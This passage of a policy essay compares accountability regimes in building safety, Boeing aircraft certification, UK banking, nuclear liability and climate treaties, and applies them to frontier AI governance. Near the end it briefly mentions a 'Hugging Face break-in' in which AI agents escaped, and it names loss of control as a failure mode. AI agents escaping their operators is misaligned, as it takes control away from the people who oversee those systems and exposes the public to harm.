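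The government had already been warned. In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block, killed six people. In 2013 the coroner asked ministers to make the official guidance on external fire spread clearer, but they had not done so by the time Grenfell burned.

Parliament passed the *Building Safety Act 2022* partly to stop residents "playing 'piggy-in-the-middle'" while landlords, managers and contractors argued about whose job it was to fix a danger, according to Clyde & Co's *Building Safety Act 2022* (2022). Every occupied residential building in England at least 18 metres or seven storeys high must now have an accountable person. This is whoever owns the shared parts of the building, such as the staircases and outside walls, or has a legal duty to repair them, as the government explains in *Safety in high-rise residential buildings* (2024). If there are several, whoever is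 responsible for the structure and exterior is the principal accountable person. A tribunal can settle any dispute about who holds the role.

The accountable person for a tall residential block must assess the risks of fire and collapse and keep residents and the new Building Safety Regulator informed. The principal accountable person registers the building and prepares a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that those risks are being managed. Ownership decides who has the job, so it doesn't depend on volunteers and can't be declined. However, the "person" may be a company, and the role begins only when people move in. Separate rules cover design and construction, and the regulator must approve the design before work starts.

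It is too early to know whether the Act has made buildings safer, since deadly tower fires are rare. The Act has also caused delays. The regulator had too few specialists, and by 2025 applications that should have taken 12 weeks were often taking most of a year, which held up new homes and repairs to dangerous ones.

### Boeing and the inspectors on its payroll

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner model but doesn't have enough staff to check everything itself. For more than 50 years it has delegated some of the work to manufacturers' employees. In 2005 it set up a programme that gave companies such as Boeing more authority to run units of these delegates. Boeing pays its delegates, but they act for the FAA. Other countries' regulators delegate too, because a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft best.

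The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without any command from the pilots, most of whom did not know it existed. MCAS relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered it on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The pilots could not regain control, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

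Some of the delegates had known about the danger. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a result he called "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four delegates knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016 another delegate raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, but he didn't tell the FAA.

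Delegates had no general duty to pass on what they knew, so not all of these silences broke a rule. They also had reasons to keep quiet. Boeing was rushing to compete with a new Airbus, and the MAX programme's managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the delegates who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure".

The FAA was also badly organised. Its officials let Boeing remove references to the MCAS software from the pilots' manual without knowing that Boeing managers had approved a more powerful version hours earlier. Boeing and the FAA later suggested that the aircraft's certification had complied with the regulations. The committee concluded that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months, the regulations needed fixing.

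In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to settle a criminal fraud charge. Prosecutors charged only one individual, Boeing's former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

A reform law that Congress passed in December 2020, reprinted in govinfo's *Title 49*, kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over the delegates. Since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new delegate at a company that designs aircraft, and it can withdraw that approval at any time. A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a delegate's work faces a civil penalty.

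The law also ordered an expert review of how well this was working at Boeing. In the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, published in February 2024, the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised its delegates, which reduced the opportunities to punish them, but that managers could still retaliate through the delegates' pay or layoff ranking. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

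A month before the panel reported, a plug covering an unused door had blown out of a two-month-old 737 MAX in flight. The cause was in manufacturing rather than design, but it raised doubts about the FAA's supervision of Boeing as a whole. The US Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General examined that supervision in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). FAA inspectors had carried out more than 300 audits in three years, far more than the 54 their policy required, but production problems persisted.

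The inspectors chose what to audit based on their own experience and what was happening on the factory floor that day. They seldom came outside the first shift from Monday to Friday, so they missed work that Boeing did at other times. The final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, and at the rate they worked, the inspectors would have needed about 68 years to audit each one once. Choosing the right things to inspect therefore matters more than the number of inspections, and this also applies to the six METR employees at Anthropic.

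After the crashes, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the certificate that declares each finished MAX fit to fly, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. The watchdog complained that the FAA had no criteria for returning this power. According to a Senate Commerce Committee document, the FAA agreed to write them, but only after deciding whether to renew Boeing's delegation.

In September 2025 the FAA began a better test, in which its own staff and Boeing's delegates issued certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months the two had produced similar findings about quality, and the FAA returned the power to Boeing in full in July 2026 (FAA, 2026). FAA inspectors will remain in Boeing's factories, according to Aviation Today's *Global Aviation Round-Up from Aircraft Value Intelligence (AVN)* (2026). The comparison is good evidence that Boeing's delegates can certify finished aircraft, but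 much weaker evidence that they would report a flaw in a new design, which is where the MAX went wrong.

### British banks after 2008

HBOS, a large British bank, made so many bad loans before the financial crisis that Lloyds took it over, and the government put about £20 billion into the merged bank. The regulator at the time fined and banned only one senior HBOS executive, Peter Cummings, who had run its corporate lending. In 2015 an independent review by the barrister Andrew Green criticised the regulator for investigating only Cummings.

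*Changing Banking for Good* (2013), the report of the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, explained why so few bankers had faced penalties. It described an "accountability firewall" that protected top bankers, who had claimed ignorance of what went wrong or hidden behind collective decisions. An investigator might find, for example, that a committee had approved a disastrous loan. Regulators had also approved people for senior jobs without recording which part of the bank each was responsible for.

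The Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, is meant to settle in advance who is answerable. Regulators must approve each senior manager before she starts work. She has a written statement of her responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how everyone's responsibilities fit together, so that it can spot any that nobody holds. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, regulators can fine or ban her if they prove she did not take the steps a reasonable person in her position would have taken.

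Parliament originally required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped this requirement before the regime began, after the industry objected, so the regulator has to prove that a manager did not take them. A separate criminal offence, with up to seven years in prison, covers reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail, but nobody has been convicted of it.

The case most relevant to AI involves TSB, a bank that moved millions of customers to a new computer system in April 2018. The system failed, and many people could not use their accounts for weeks. Sabis, a company owned by the same Spanish group as TSB, had built and run the system, using many subcontractors. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, £81,620 for not making sure that Sabis was ready. His statement of responsibilities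 covered outsourcing, so he could not avoid responsibility by blaming the supplier. If the clinic manager in the chatbot example had faced a similar penalty, the software firm would have found it harder to hide its worst test results.

Whether the regime has made banks safer is unclear. The Bank of England's regulatory arm evaluated it in 2020, and most of the firms and managers it surveyed thought that behaviour had improved. But they were answering their own regulator, and there was no comparable group of banks without the regime. Enforcement has been rare, which could mean that managers have become careful or that regulators find the rules hard to use. The first senior manager to be fined was Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, who had to pay £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Ireland, Australia, Singapore and Hong Kong have adopted similar regimes, but in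 2025 the British government proposed to simplify its own because firms complained about the paperwork.

### Nuclear power

Congress decided who would pay for a reactor accident before any American power company had had one. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst plausible accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Private insurers would cover only about $60 million. Dozens of companies supply parts, fuel or engineering for a reactor, and any of them might be sued after an accident. The manufacturers warned that they would not build commercial plants without protection.

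Most countries with nuclear power channel liability for accidents to the plant's operator. The operator must compensate victims whether or not it was careless, and nobody can sue its suppliers. Victims don't have to find out which company made a faulty valve, and each operator knows that it must insure itself. Treaties agreed in Paris in 1960 and Vienna in 1963 apply the rule across borders, and many of the countries that adopted it also limited how much an operator has to pay.

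The American version, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, leaves suppliers legally liable but requires the operator's cover to pay for them too. That cover now starts with $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, plus a small surcharge. With roughly 95 reactors, the total comes to about $16 billion. Companies have no liability above that, and Congress has promised only to decide what to do next.

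Critics call this limit a subsidy, because operators don't pay to insure the part of a disaster that exceeds it. The subsidy's value depends on how likely such a disaster is. If the worst accident did $100 billion in damage, $84 billion of it would be above the limit. The table shows what that exemption would be worth each year, on average, to the operator of one reactor.

| Chance of the accident, per reactor per year | Average uninsured loss per reactor per year |
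|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $84,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $840,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8.4 million |

Published estimates vary just as widely. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990, Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes lowered that estimate to about $2.3 million in 1998, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000 in 2008.

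Two accidents have tested arrangements of this kind. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million, well within the limit. Japan, which channels liability to the operator without a cap, had a worse accident at Fukushima in 2011. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had cover of 120 billion yen but has had to pay out more than 10 trillion, so the government took control of the company and lent it the money. Residents also sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors, but a Tokyo court dismissed the case because the law made TEPCO solely liable. Channelling therefore gave victims a clear defendant, but it also protected companies that might have shared the fault. Even without a cap, compensation was limited to what the operator or the state could afford.

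The American pool may also have made the plants safer. Each operator can lose money from an accident at another company's plant, so it has a reason to care how its competitors behave. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experts from other companies to inspect and grade each plant. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees attributed much of the institute's influence to this shared vulnerability. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the institute's first two decades, although government regulation also tightened in that period.

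### Climate change

Every country and almost everyone alive contributes to climate change, and there is no world government to tell them to stop. In 1992 governments agreed that they had "common but differentiated responsibilities", but not on how those responsibilities differed. Three ways of measuring carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement rank three large countries in different orders.

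| Measure | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's emissions today | About 13% | About 32% | About 8% |
| Share of all emissions since 1750 | About 24% | About 15% | About 4% |
| Tonnes per person per year | About 14 | About 9 | About 2 |

In climate policy, each government can choose the measure of responsibility that requires the least of it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for rich countries. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that did not also bind developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. The Paris Agreement of 2015, which the United States has now left twice, lets each country write its own pledge and imposes no penalty for missing it. In this way it resembles the safety frameworks that AI developers write for themselves.

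Companies and consumers also shift responsibility to each other. Richard Heede calculated in 2014 that 63 percent of industrial emissions of carbon dioxide and methane since 1751 came from the products of 90 fossil fuel and cement producers. But most of the emissions from a barrel of oil come when a customer burns it. In the 2000s BP promoted an online calculator that let people work out their own carbon footprint. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes analysed ExxonMobil's public statements in 2021 and found that its newspaper advertisements stressed consumers' demand for energy and played down the company's part in supplying it. Drivers without access to public transport can reasonably reply that they have little choice.

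Courts have occasionally decided how much one party must do about a shared problem. The Netherlands argued that its own emissions were too small to matter, but in 2019 its Supreme Court ruled that every country must do its part and ordered the government to cut emissions by at least 25 percent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government narrowly met the target, with help from the pandemic. A Dutch court also ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45 percent by 2030, but an appeal court overturned the order in 2024. The appeal court accepted that Shell had a duty to reduce emissions, but doubted that selling less fuel would help if other companies supplied its customers instead. Thompson rejects the argument that someone else would have done the same thing as an excuse for past actions, but it is harder to dismiss when a court has to decide whether an order would achieve anything.

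The Paris pledges have had some effect. In 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme projected warming of about 2.8 degrees by 2100 under current policies, which is less than most forecasts made before Paris but well above the agreement's limits. Global emissions were still at a record high.

Governments did much better with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, phasing out about 99 percent of them under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Only a few dozen companies made the chemicals, substitutes were feasible, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Frontier AI looks more like ozone than carbon in that a handful of companies train the most capable models, on chips from even fewer manufacturers. However, nobody has a safe substitute that would give companies and governments what they want from a more capable model.

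### What frontier AI has and lacks

The remedies depend on conditions that AI only partly meets. The table lists four of them: an identifiable operator of the dangerous system, an inspector able to judge it, a known way for it to fail, and a single legal authority.

| Remedy | Identifiable operator | Capable inspector | Known failure mode | One jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable person for a building | Essential | Needed to judge the safety case | Yes, fire and collapse | Yes, buildings don't move |
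| Approved delegates in aviation | Essential | Essential | Mostly, from decades of accidents | Not essential, because regulators cooperate |
| Named senior managers in banks | Essential | Needed to judge conduct more than technology | Useful but not essential | Yes, a British licence |
| Channelled liability and a shared pool | Essential | Needed to license plants | Needed to set a price | Treaties can extend it |
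| National climate pledges | Each state | None with power to enforce | Yes | None |
| **Does frontier AI have it?** | Yes, if the developer runs the model; no, once anyone can download it | Very few, mostly by invitation | For some misuse; much less for loss of control | No |

Named managers would be the easiest remedy to transfer to AI. A law could require each frontier developer to name the executive who answers for protecting model weights, starting a training run and reporting an accident. The law would not need an agreed test for misalignment, because the regulator would judge whether the executive had taken reasonable steps given what the company knew. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators would have known from the start whose job it was to notice that the agents had escaped. But a country would need a regulator with the power to approve and ban these executives, and naming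 a manager at one company would not slow its rivals.

Naming an accountable person could work for models that a company runs on its own computers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, there may be thousands of copies and no equivalent of the building's owner. The law could still make the developer accountable for the decision to publish, and each deployer accountable for its own use.

Aviation's remedy most resembles embedded evaluators, but it is the hardest to copy quickly. The FAA had decades of experience and its own engineers, and it still missed a dangerous design because its delegates didn't report what they knew. A government with few AI specialists would depend even more on the people it was meant to check. It could at least take the easier steps of giving evaluators a legal duty to report serious dangers, protecting their pay and careers from the company, and penalising managers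 who interfere.

Having several jurisdictions can help when one is slow to act. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did. Each had the authority to act without waiting for the FAA, which had certified the aircraft. However, a country can keep an unsafe airliner out of its airspace more easily than it can keep out an AI agent that operates over the internet.

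A shared pool would give AI developers a reason to inspect each other. If five companies each had to pay up to $10 billion after a disaster at any one of them, each would want to know about careless training runs at the other four. Setting the premiums would be very difficult, since estimates of nuclear risk differ by a factor of more than 30 even though reactors are well studied. A small pool with a low cap would also protect developers from most of the cost of the worst accidents in exchange for little money.

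Three of the five fields, building safety, aviation and banking, got the remedies described here only after a disaster, and slowly even then. The Building Safety Act came five years after Grenfell, the duty to approve new delegates took effect more than three years after the first MAX crash, and the Senior Managers Regime began eight years after the banks failed. Earlier, smaller warnings had not been enough. Ministers left the fire guidance unclear after Lakanal House, and the FAA kept the MAX flying for nearly five months after the first crash.

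Manufacturers refused to build commercial nuclear reactors until a liability law protected them, which gave Congress something to bargain with. AI developers have not waited for protection, so legislators lack that advantage. But some developers want protection from lawsuits or a single federal law in place of the states' rules, and Congress could offer either in exchange for named managers, inspectors with a duty to report, and a shared fund to pay victims.
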